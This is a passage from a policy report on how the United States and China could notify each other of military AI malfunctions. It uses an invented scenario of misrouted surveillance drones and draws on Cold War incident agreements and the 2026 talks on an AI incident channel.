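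For the drone scenario, this suggests that Washington would probably not order strikes if the destroyer shot the drones down, so a misreading might be less dangerous than one involving a crewed aircraft. But expecting such restraint also gives the captain less reason to wait before firing. In another wargame Lin-Greenberg reports, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected no retaliation. The restraint he found might not apply if a stray drone killed sailors on the destroyer, because the victims would be human.

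Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports that some wargame players preferred to send a crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game". An approach by uncrewed aircraft may therefore look less threatening, which would help a state that honestly reports an incident. But all the players and survey respondents were on the American side, and nobody knows whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way. Human pilots also controlled the drones remotely, so no player had to decide whether software was to blame.

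Other experiments cover related questions. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, a 2016 survey experiment, asked experts and the public about deploying drones, shooting them down and retaliating for their loss. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants on how people assign blame when a human and a machine each contribute to harm. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a 2026 experiment, does include Chinese respondents, along with Americans, Brazilians and Germans. However, it measured how the risk of hitting the wrong target affects support for using the weapons, not how people respond to a rival's accident.

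None of these studies shows how officials would react to a rival's claim that its autonomous system had malfunctioned. Researchers could test this with Lin-Greenberg's method. They could give teams of officers and civilian officials the same scenario, in which a rival's aircraft approach without explanation, and vary whether a notice arrives, whether it blames a crew or software, and whether the aircraft turn back. Chinese participants would be the hardest to recruit but the most informative for a US-China channel.

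### Would the proposed remedies help?

Several proposals would give states less to lose by reporting honestly. One is a notice limited to the bare facts, which protects secret systems. The Polish case suggests that a recipient can use such facts while doubting everything else. Such a notice would also have discouraged China from adding a story about weather research to its claim about the wind. But it leaves out most of what could reveal intent.

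The two governments could also agree that a notice is not an admission of liability and that neither will use it to demand compensation. The EP-3 collision of 2001 is a partial precedent. The United States secured the crew's release with a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for landing without clearance, but it did not accept blame for the collision. That took 11 days of diplomacy, whereas standard wording would be ready in advance. The agreement could not prevent political blame, though, so a government that fears humiliation more than a claim for damages would still hesitate to report.

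Confidentiality addresses that fear more directly. CNAS argues that private communication lowers the pressure to save face or show strength in public. Triolo told VOA that an AI incident channel could be useful even when tensions are high, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. But a private promise binds a government less than a public one, and a government that lies risks less embarrassment if its notice stays secret. The two sides could keep notices confidential by default but allow the recipient to publish one if it can show that the sender lied. They would have to agree on what counts as proof, or an angry recipient could publish every notice it disliked.

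All these protections help liars as well as honest senders. Suppose that without them, honest governments send a notice after 40% of accidents, and deceptive ones after 10% of deliberate acts. A notice then raises the recipient's estimate of an accident from 70% to about 90%. If the protections raise both figures to 90%, many more notices arrive, but each one leaves the estimate at 70%. The recipient hears about more accidents early but can no longer treat a notice as evidence that the event was an accident. That may still be a good trade when the notice predicts something the recipient can observe, such as a recall, but it is a poor one when the recipient has only the sender's word.

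Reciprocal routine reports are meant to build that missing trust. Each side might report a few minor incidents every quarter, so that neither looks uniquely incompetent and staff become familiar with each other's reports. The reports would build a track record only if the recipient could check them, for example by comparing a stray drone's reported track with its own radar, or with log entries that the sender had fixed in advance with a hash commitment. Reports about faults that nobody outside the headquarters could see would prove little. To keep either side from reporting only harmless events, the two governments could require a report whenever an uncrewed aircraft came within an agreed distance of the other side's ships without orders. The recipient would then notice missing reports as well as false ones. Beijing might object that most of these encounters happen near China, and see the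 exchange as another measure that makes American patrols safer.

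## What should both sides do once a notice has been sent?

In the drone scenario, the notice reaches the destroyer's captain at 18:10 and the last drone turns back a minute later. The incident could still get worse because the software that misidentified the ship is still in use, Chinese fighters may be on their way, and each headquarters is guessing what the other will do next. An agreement on notices should also set out what both sides do until the incident is over.

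### From first notice to closure

The table continues the drone scenario with invented times. For each step, it shows what can go wrong when only one side cooperates.

| Step | In the drone scenario | If only the United States cooperates | If only China cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the system and say so | The watch team switches off automatic route changes at 18:07 and reports this at 18:10 | The captain fires anyway, and US patrols are weaker for nothing | The captain waits while the software can still send more drones |
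| Acknowledge | The duty officer in Beijing confirms receipt at 18:08 | Washington cannot tell whether anyone has read the notice | Beijing confirms receipt, but nobody in Washington answers its questions |
| Hold | Until 20:00, neither side moves forces closer or lets software order them closer | Chinese fighters take up better positions while US ships stay put | More US aircraft arrive, and the notice looks like a trick |
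| Update | Messages follow every ten minutes until the drones are clear, then at 19:00 | Washington does not learn what the destroyer's radar shows | Silence makes the captain suspect an attack |
| Tell leaders | Only if agreed conditions are met | The president calls about an incident Xi has not heard of | Beijing treats as a crisis what Washington treats as a fault |

The hold is the easiest step to abuse, because each side gains if it moves while the other stands still. The two governments could limit it mostly to things both can observe, such as how close ships and aircraft come and whether targeting radars are on. Automated responses are harder to check. The Chinese side cannot see whether American software can still redirect drones, so it would have to rely on Washington's word. Neither side would give up the right to defend itself during a hold.

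The hold also needs an end time, since an open-ended one would favour whichever side benefits from delay. But if the hold ends at 20:00, both sides might prepare to move at exactly that time, so the duty officers could speak at 19:45 and extend it by half an hour if any drone is still unaccounted for.

Officials might tell their leaders if there is an injury, a shot fired, a failed recall, two missed updates in a row, or signs of the same fault near nuclear forces. The incident would close once the drones had landed and both sides had confirmed the end of the hold and set a date for a review. The United States should also announce when it switches automatic route changes back on. If the fault returned an hour after an unannounced restart, Beijing would have good reason to doubt the earlier messages too.

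### The cost of switching a system off

Suspending a command system in a crisis leaves commanders with a slower and less complete picture when they may need to fight. They may also have no backup, since Maven has already replaced several older systems. If the suspension is announced, a rival also learns when to attack.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 10% chance that the software will misdirect more drones in the next two hours, and that this would cause a loss of 50 units. The expected loss from leaving it on is 5. On a calm night, the chance of an attack in those two hours is 0.1%, and fighting without the software would add 1,000 to the losses. The expected loss from suspending it is therefore 1, so the watch team should suspend it. In a crisis, the chance of an attack might be 2%, which raises the expected loss from suspension to 20, more than the expected loss from leaving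 the software on.

But a crisis also makes another stray approach more dangerous. If the loss from one rises from 50 to 300, the expected loss from leaving the software on is 30, and suspension is again the better choice. Officers may overlook this because their training focuses mostly on readiness for an attack. A narrower suspension would make the choice easier. Switching off only the automatic route changes would leave the shared picture intact, though people would have to steer the drones.

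A tabletop exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran for the US State Department offers some evidence of what people might do. The players, who included AI researchers and policy specialists, advised the leader of a country in a crisis involving four fictional states. Over several rounds, they considered whether to bring AI into nuclear command, how to respond when an adversary did so, and what to do when someone attacked their decision-support software. In the later rounds, the software also helped to choose targets.

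Players trusted machines less than people and also worried that an adversary had corrupted the data. Even so, they were willing to leave the systems on during the crisis, partly to get better data on the systems' accuracy. Some would test the systems this way but were not comfortable using them. Players saw few problems with a program for reducing casualties, but one that analysed the risk of escalation was far more controversial.

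The AI researchers and policymakers sometimes used the same words differently. The researchers took "explainability" to mean technical methods for showing how a model reaches an output, while the policymakers often took it to mean that an expert could describe the process to them. A duty officer who asks an engineer to "explain" a fault could run into the same confusion.

These findings come from a discussion among advisers, so they cannot show how a watch team would behave with drones in the air and a rival waiting for an answer. Wehsener and colleagues say that decision-makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results. The exercise also cannot show how Chinese or Russian officers would decide. Still, if people who distrust a system would leave it on in a crisis, an agreement that relies on quick suspension should specify in advance which functions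 to switch off.

### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

A hold is easier to keep if both sides already follow rules about how close they may come. The US and Soviet navies agreed on such rules in 1972, after several years of their ships bumping each other and their aircraft making threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The US navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

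*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the agreement's main terms. Ships must keep well clear of each other, and those watching the other navy must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine lights on their bridges. They must signal their manoeuvres. The navies must normally give three to five days' warning of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. They exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés, and meet every year to review the agreement. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

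Rules like these make a notice more informative. If drones normally had to stay 30 kilometres from foreign warships, the captain would know that the eight aircraft were breaking a rule, and Washington would have a specific breach to explain.

Supporters say the agreement had a large effect. Pedrozo (2012) writes that over 40 years it "all but eliminated" unsafe flying and ship handling when the two countries' forces operated close together. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to FAS. The improvement did follow the agreement, but a shared interest may explain both, as with the NRRCs.

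The record since then is more mixed. The U.S. Naval Institute describes several unsafe, low passes by Russian attack aircraft over American warships in the Baltic and Black seas after Russia became involved in Ukraine and Syria. The agreement also created a committee to consider fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but after 45 years the two sides had still not settled the question.

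### Reviewing incidents when relations are bad

The annual reviews may be the most useful part of the agreement for AI. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the USS *Harlan County* was watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States said Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules six times in eight days, and two more incidents followed. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could then claim a breach and demand a new agreement. He also pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the Americans went to Moscow for it.

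The American hosts showed their displeasure by not providing lavish entertainment outside the capital. The Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 it saw the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia. Cutting back on hospitality let Washington protest while still holding the meeting. A US-China review of AI incidents could use a similar form of protest, since Beijing has cancelled the MMCA talks when relations soured.

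The meetings also changed behaviour. Lehman said in 1983 that when a form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The US Navy changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Copp (2016) reported that the navies still held the review in 2016, although they no longer had regular contact because of Russia's annexation of Crimea. According to the US Navy, the pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020, but the two sides met in Moscow in May 2021. Their high-level military contacts lapsed that autumn, and gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026) reports that they agreed to restore them only in February 2026.

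A review depends on good records. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction the Navy has since replaced, told crews to report a possible violation promptly by message and not to delay further messages while they gathered documents. A detailed report was due within 15 working days, with a timeline, a reconstruction of both sides' movements, and photographs or video. The instruction called video "by far the most convincing evidence" and asked crews to include part of their own ship in the picture to give a sense of distance. Units also had to report when Russia accused them of a violation, and keep their records until the review was over.

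The US Navy could raise an incident with the Russian attaché shortly after it happened. The instruction specified that these exchanges "are not diplomatic protests", which kept technical discussion separate from political complaints. An AI channel could copy this rule so that each side could ask about a strange movement without accusing the other.

The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022) warned that crews were underreporting incidents with Russia, which left the annual review with incomplete information. It told commanders to report when in doubt, and noted that an encounter could look safe and professional but still break the rules. Incidents involving AI could easily be underreported too, since a watch team that recalls eight drones before anyone is hurt may see no reason to file a report.

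In the drone scenario, the two sides would review the incident by comparing their timelines, checking whether each step met its target time, and examining any evidence they had agreed to share. Godek and Elmgren include such reviews among the four functions of their proposed US-China dialogue. The United States could then say what it had changed, for example that drones now need an officer's approval before approaching any warship. By the next annual meeting, China would be able to tell from its radar records whether the problem had recurred.

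In one respect, software is easier to correct than a navy's habits, because one update can change how every drone behaves. But a later update could accidentally bring the old behaviour back, so the review should cover major updates as well as incidents.

### The 1989 agreement and command networks

The Incidents at Sea Agreement became the model for a broader agreement. In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested a similar forum for avoiding confrontations on land and in territorial waters. A joint working group met six times between October 1988 and May 1989. Crowe and his Soviet counterpart, General Mikhail Moiseev, signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities in June 1989. According to *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, these were the first such negotiations led by military officers.

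The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990) is unusual because it covers command and control directly. It defines interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems used to control forces, and it requires both sides to take measures to prevent interference that could harm people or damage equipment. Under Article VI, forces that detect such interference "may inform" the other side if they think it is responsible. If the other side finds that its activities are the cause, it "shall" act quickly to end them. An annex sets radio frequencies and gives standard phrases for reporting the problem and the expected response.

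This is close to what an AI channel would need when one side's automated jamming disrupts the other's command system by mistake. The affected side does not have to prove intent, and the other side has to investigate and stop. But the duty applies only in peacetime and only to forces operating near each other, so it would not clearly cover an attack launched from another continent on a database. It is also unclear whether falsified data would count, because the network might keep working while carrying it. The article does not cover a fault in a state's own software, as in the drone scenario.

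The agreement's rules on accidental entry into the other side's territory fit the drone scenario better. Crews who stray across a border must keep trying to make contact. The other side gives them instructions, and they either leave or go to a place it designates. There, it must look after them, protect their equipment and help with repairs. Both sides therefore know what to do before anyone has explained the mistake. A drone has no crew to answer the radio, so a version of these rules for AI systems would need a contact at the headquarters that controls the drone.

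The chiefs of the two armed forces exchange information about incidents through defence attachés, and a Joint Military Commission is supposed to meet at least once a year. Much less public evidence exists about the effect of this agreement than about that of the naval one. Article VI shows that rivals were willing to write a rule about command networks, but not that the rule has ever stopped an incident.

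### From ships to software

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled partly on the 1972 rules. It would govern how autonomous systems behave around other countries' forces, mainly at sea and in the air. States could also tell each other about planned deployments in disputed areas, hold military consultations and perhaps set up a hotline for incidents in progress. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but it would have to be written down so that states knew what to expect.

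Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, the old European rules on how ships could attack and seize each other in wartime. Warships and privateers spent long periods out of contact with their governments, so states needed common rules for captains they could not supervise. Autonomous drones present a similar problem. A rival cannot inspect a drone's code but can see whether the drone keeps its distance, so rules about behaviour are much easier to check than rules about programming.

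The bans on close approaches and simulated attacks would also work well for autonomous systems, since a ship's radar can detect both. So would advance warning, which navies could use to announce where autonomous systems will be operating. Signals need more work, because a drone would have to send and interpret them automatically or pass them to an operator. Horowitz and Scharre suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio broadcasts. They acknowledge that states might send misleading signals, and that a system can change its degree of autonomy during a mission.

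Rules that depend on a captain's judgement are the hardest to transfer to software. The 1972 agreement requires aircraft commanders to use "the greatest caution and prudence" near the other side's forces. A pilot can act on that, but a programmer has to turn it into distances, speeds and angles. Software therefore needs the kind of fixed limits that American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on. Even those limits would not cover a planning system ashore, which does nothing visible from outside until it moves something.

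The proposal also considers unilateral rules, such as a state announcing that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired on first. If every state did this, none of the systems should start a fight. But in the drone scenario, armed drones with this rule would return fire if the captain shot at them, turning an accident into a battle. A faulty sensor that reported an incoming missile could have the same result.

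States may also abandon the rules when they gain by breaking them. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to attack to follow prize law, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A rule that made drones much less useful in combat would probably fail in the same way, so peacetime rules have better prospects. Horowitz and Scharre found some Chinese interest in such rules. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, called for US-China confidence-building measures, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. Horowitz and Scharre also caution that incidents between US and Chinese forces have continued despite existing agreements on safety at sea and in the air.

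### Rehearsing the sequence together

The 1989 agreement commits both sides to test their communication channels. A joint exercise for AI incidents could also test the whole sequence. Organisers would give one duty room a simulated fault at an unannounced time, and staff on both sides would acknowledge the notice, agree a hold, send updates and close the incident. In some rounds, organisers could tell one side to miss an update or break the hold, to see whether the other asks for an explanation or responds with force.

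A training tape caused the false alarm at Cheyenne Mountain, so every message would need a clear exercise label, and none should reach live command software. The two governments could start with fictional countries and invented equipment, so that neither has to reveal how its own systems fail.

Such exercises would be better at finding practical faults than at predicting what either side would do in a crisis, because the players know no missile is coming. A military might also respond slowly on purpose, to keep its rival from learning how fast it can act.

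## What have governments agreed so far, and does it cover military command systems?

The United States and China have not published an incident procedure that they could rehearse. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and their armed forces agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication. The announcements do not say whether either arrangement would cover a malfunction in a military command system.

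### Talks before the agreement

The first government talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, ended without a joint statement. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology.

Presidents Biden and Xi made a firmer statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. But the statement covers only the final decision. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 would have been consistent with it, because the faulty system misled people but left the decision to them. The statement also does not call for either government to tell the other about a fault.

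President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reports that he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The agreement on an incident channel came four months later, when Xi visited Washington.

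The channel seems to have grown out of economic talks, not military ones. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI discussions within trade consultations. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. According to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), Bessent said the two sides had discussed cyberattacks by non-state groups and AI agents getting out of control. A military could use AI agents, but neither example is specifically military.

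### What the September texts say

The American and Chinese governments each published a list of results, and the passages on AI are almost the same. In both, the governments announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, then add one sentence on a bilateral channel for incidents. The American passage is in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and is quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese passage is in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

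The differences are small but could matter. The American text uses "super intelligence" (SI) where the Chinese text uses "AI". If SI means AI, as it does when the Trump administration uses the term, then an "SI incident" includes a fault in the software that plans the drones' routes. But an official who did not want to report the fault could argue that a route planner is not super intelligence. That argument would be harder to make under the Chinese wording.

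The dates also differ. Washington expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing expected it "in November 2026", so an October meeting would have matched only the American text.

Neither passage defines an incident, and neither includes or excludes military systems. Arab 48 points out that the White House document names no operating procedure or responsible agency. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Xi wanted AI to stay "always under human control", while Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is". A notification channel is compatible with both positions, which may be why the two presidents could agree on it.

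### Did the November dialogue take place?

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan so far in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the two countries were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents. Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which relays a report in The Hindu, gives much the same account.

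The closest thing to a deadline in the public record is the word "promptly", and the closest thing to a threshold is "serious". Both words come from a speech, so they don't commit any government to anything, and Beijing may have different wording in mind. Bessent's emphasis on testing models before release again suggests he was thinking mainly of commercial AI companies.

It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that an AI-specific meeting was expected that month. The Korea Times thought that the "next exchange" probably meant the meeting between Trump and Xi at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. They met on 19 November and discussed AI. If that counted as the exchange, both governments did what their texts said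 they would. But the presidents are unlikely to have settled which duty officer answers the line, so officials would still need to meet. None of the November accounts describes the channel as open.

### The understanding on human control

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him giving a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

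Under the broader version, which requires a human to be involved in every military decision that AI makes, the drone flights in the scenario broke the rule because the software changed their routes without anyone's approval. The narrower version covers only major operations, so it would not apply to eight unarmed surveillance aircraft changing course. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approves each action or only that an officer is watching a screen and could intervene.

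The new understanding covers much more of command and control than the 2024 Lima statement, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments put the Lima commitment in writing, whereas the evidence for the new understanding comes from American officials' accounts of a private conversation.

A strict rule on human involvement would also not require anyone to send a notice, and it might discourage one. "Nobody ordered this course" is the most useful sentence in the first notice to the destroyer, but under such a rule the sender would be admitting to breaking a promise between presidents. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing that promptly reporting an unordered action does not count as admitting a violation. On the other hand, a clear rule could make an honest notice easier to believe, since the recipient would know what the sender was supposed to prevent.

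Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Negotiators also need such scenarios for an incident channel, to test whether a proposed trigger catches the right events.

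### The military track

The Chinese list of results from September has eight numbered items, and the AI channel is the seventh. A separate paragraph below them says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Beijing therefore presented the memorandum and the AI channel as separate things.

The US–China working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2–3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, relaying the South China Morning Post, calls this the group's first meeting. It was the first since the September announcement, but China's defence ministry counts it as the fourth, according to Xinhua's *国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026). Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) says the group meets annually. If the ministry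 is counting from 2020, when the two militaries set up their crisis communications group, the group did not meet in several of the years since.

Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side. Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy bureau director in the PLA's Office of International Military Cooperation, led the Chinese side. Both are suited to negotiating a working-level channel, but neither would be on duty during an incident such as a drone straying off course.

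According to Newsroom America's summary of the Pentagon's account, they discussed "additional channels" for managing crises and ways to communicate quickly and effectively. The Chinese ministry said they had discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither account mentions AI or says that the memorandum was ready to sign.

Other military contacts have resumed. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads the US Indo-Pacific Command, met General Yang Zhibin of China's Eastern Theater Command in Canada in August. UA.News reports that it was the first in-person meeting between holders of those posts in two years. The two navies then held the annual MMCA meeting in Shanghai on 18–20 November, while their presidents were in Shenzhen. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), in the Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times, reports that they reviewed how well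 both sides had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027. An approach by surveillance drones that nobody had ordered would be an obvious topic, but nothing suggests that they chose it.

All this happened while relations were unusually warm, so it doesn't show whether Beijing would keep talking, or answer the Defense Telephone Link (DTL), once relations worsened.

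### Would either track cover the drones?

The AI channel is supposed to deal with AI incidents and the memorandum is supposed to connect the armed forces, but the public texts and accounts do not describe either as doing both. The table compares them with what a notification channel for command systems would need.

| Need | AI incident channel | Military memorandum and working group |
|---|---|---|
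| Trigger | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", undefined; Bessent speaks of serious ones | Not public; the talks concern crises and miscalculation |
| Named officials | None named; Bessent has been the main American spokesman | Negotiators named, but no duty officers |
| Deadline | None in the texts; Bessent says "promptly" | None announced for the memorandum; the DTL has its own slow timetable |
| Message form | Not public | Not public; "additional channels" under discussion |
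| Checking | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Follow-up | The dialogue could review incidents, but neither text says so | The MMCA meetings already review encounters at sea and in the air |

Both tracks cover the drone scenario if they are read broadly. The software that chose the wrong route is AI, nobody excluded military software, and eight aircraft flying at a destroyer are clearly a matter for crisis communication. But a narrow reading would leave the scenario outside both tracks, because officials on the AI track could treat the event as a military encounter and officers on the military track could treat it as a technical problem for someone else.

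A notice sent through the military track looks more likely to reach the destroyer in time, because that track's Chinese participants belong to the PLA. The captain would also have little reason to care which agreement the notice came under. But if the two militaries afterwards handled the event as an ordinary unsafe approach, the technical staff on the AI track might never learn about it, and perhaps nobody would ask whether other drones run the same software.

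On the AI track, by contrast, a notice could reach somebody who understands route-planning software but has no authority to call a theatre command. Bessent's role does not mean the Treasury would host the line, and researchers have suggested several more suitable offices. But until the governments choose one, outsiders cannot tell how a notice would get from the channel to a ship.

It is even less clear which channel would cover a malfunction in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Neither side would want to discuss it through a channel designed for commercial AI, and the memorandum's public description does not mention nuclear forces. The United States and the Soviet Union partly addressed this problem in 1971, when they agreed to report interference with missile-warning systems to each other. The United States and China have no published equivalent of that agreement.

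The negotiators may be working out confidential terms on these questions, and governments often announce an idea before they settle its details. As a rough comparison, the first hotline opened almost five months after Moscow accepted the idea. At that pace, counting from the September summit, the AI channel would open in February 2027, so it was not yet late in early December. But the hotline linked two known offices and carried any message their leaders chose to send. An AI incident channel also needs a definition of what to report, which could take much longer.

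### Agreements beyond Washington and Beijing

The 2007 agreement between India and Pakistan on accidents relating to nuclear weapons has several features that the September texts lack. Each government must immediately notify the other of an accident that could cause radioactive fallout harmful to both countries or create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement designates the hotlines between their foreign ministries and between their directors of military operations for urgent messages. It also restricts what information either government may pass on to a third country, which makes candor less risky.

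The agreement would not cover a fault in software that moves conventional forces, just as it did not cover India's misfired BrahMos. A fault in nuclear command software might qualify, but only if officials decided that it was a nuclear weapons accident and that it carried one of the two risks. The agreement also does not mention false alarms in warning systems.

The UN opened a global directory of contacts for cyber incidents in May 2024, and more than 100 countries have since joined. Each can list a diplomat and a technical expert, and the UN periodically checks that the contacts respond. If someone had tampered with the drones' planning software over a network, American officials could use the directory to find the right person in another government. But participants have no duty to explain an ordinary software error, which is not a cyberattack. The directory's main lesson for AI is that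 many rival states will agree to name contacts if they have to promise little else.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In a 2025 follow-up, it arranged informal discussions in Geneva. That year it also adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, with the United States and Russia voting against. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and none of these creates a way to report an incident.

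The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost the endorsement of the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here. Both endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed document from Seoul in 2024, and neither country endorsed the outcome of the third summit, in Spain in February 2026. The meetings still help the states that attend compare practices and agree on vocabulary, but they cannot oblige American or Chinese officers to use a notification channel.

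The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have held talks on reducing nuclear risks since 2009. In January 2022 their leaders jointly stated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that sentence in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). In September, Trump had also called for arms control talks among the three countries, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The sentence expresses a shared interest in avoiding accidents, but it gives duty officers no instructions, and Russia signed the 2022 version weeks before it invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

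### Two states or many?

A channel between two states is easier to design. The United States and China would need phrases in only two languages, could fit the procedure to the encounters they have, and would not have to reveal their software faults to anyone else. The channel would also fill a gap, because the two countries have no equivalent of the NRRCs.

The drawback is that an incident may involve more than two states. The crew of a Philippine or Japanese ship near the destroyer could see the same eight drones. An ally might use the same software and need to know about the fault. In Ruhl's example, where an AI system causes trouble from a third country, Washington and Beijing would also depend on information that neither has.

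Connecting every pair of countries separately soon becomes unwieldy. The nine countries with nuclear weapons would need 36 lines. With a shared hub, each country would need only one connection, but somebody would have to run the hub, and a notice sent through it would take longer to arrive unless it went straight to the state concerned.

Sending each notice to everyone would avoid choosing recipients, but it would make governments more reluctant to send one. In the earlier invented example, a notice to one rival had a benefit of 40 and a disclosure harm of 10. Suppose that each additional recipient adds 1 to the harm, because it may leak the notice or learn from the weakness, and adds nothing to the benefit, because it would not have misread the event. A notice to 31 states would then break even. A notice to 100 would have a harm of 109, so the government would not send it.

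States have tried both bilateral and multilateral agreements on notifying each other of missile launches. The 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow has survived the war in Ukraine. The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 asks its more than 140 members to announce launches to one another, but China is not a member. A wide agreement can therefore leave out the relationship in which a misreading would be most dangerous.

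Other states can copy or join a channel that began between two. After the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, France made a similar agreement with the Soviet Union in 1976, and Britain did so in 1977. Several other Western navies later copied the 1972 rules on incidents at sea. The American NRRC also expanded beyond its original two-state role when it began handling notices under the Vienna Document.

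It is probably best to start with the United States and China but write the message format so that other governments can use it. REAIM or the UN could promote common terms and encourage governments to name contacts, without seeing anyone's incident reports. If the drones also threatened a Philippine ship, Washington could send Manila the same seven fields over a separate line, with the position and the request changed.
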